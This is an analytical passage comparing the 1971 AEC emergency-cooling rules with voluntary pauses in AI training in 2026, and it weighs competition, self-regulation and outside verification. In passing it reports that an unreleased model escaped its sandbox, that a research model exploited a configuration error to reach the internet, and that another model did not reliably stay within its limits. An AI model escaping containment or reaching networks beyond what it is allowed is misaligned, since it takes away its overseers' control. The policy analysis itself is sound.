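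In 1971 the AEC's new rules on emergency cooling forced some reactors to run at lower power, whereas the AI companies that slowed down in 2026 chose to. In August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The same month, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September, for 11 days according to The Tribune, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Later that month, news came out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

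These decisions are evidence against the view that competition makes any pause impossible. The eleven days lost were 3 per cent of a year, which is comparable to the power cuts of 2 to 8 per cent that the AEC expected at three reactors. But the AEC's limits applied to every company, every day until a plant met the criteria, whereas OpenAI's rivals could keep training when it stopped.

The AEC also acted on laboratory test results, before any power reactor had lost its cooling in the way the commission feared, whereas the August and September pauses came after models had got out. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a closer parallel, because OpenAI's internal tests had shown that the model did not reliably stay within its limits.

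Hendrycks and colleagues doubted in 2025 that voluntary halts could work between major powers, because militaries want the abilities that would trigger a halt. Nothing in 2026 tested that claim. Individual companies did stop for days or weeks to repair their safeguards, but that is much easier than giving up a capability for good.

The AI developers also decided for themselves when their repairs were good enough. The Atomic Energy Commission was hardly independent of the nuclear industry it promoted, but utilities could not exempt themselves from its criteria. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times reports that three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they had found.
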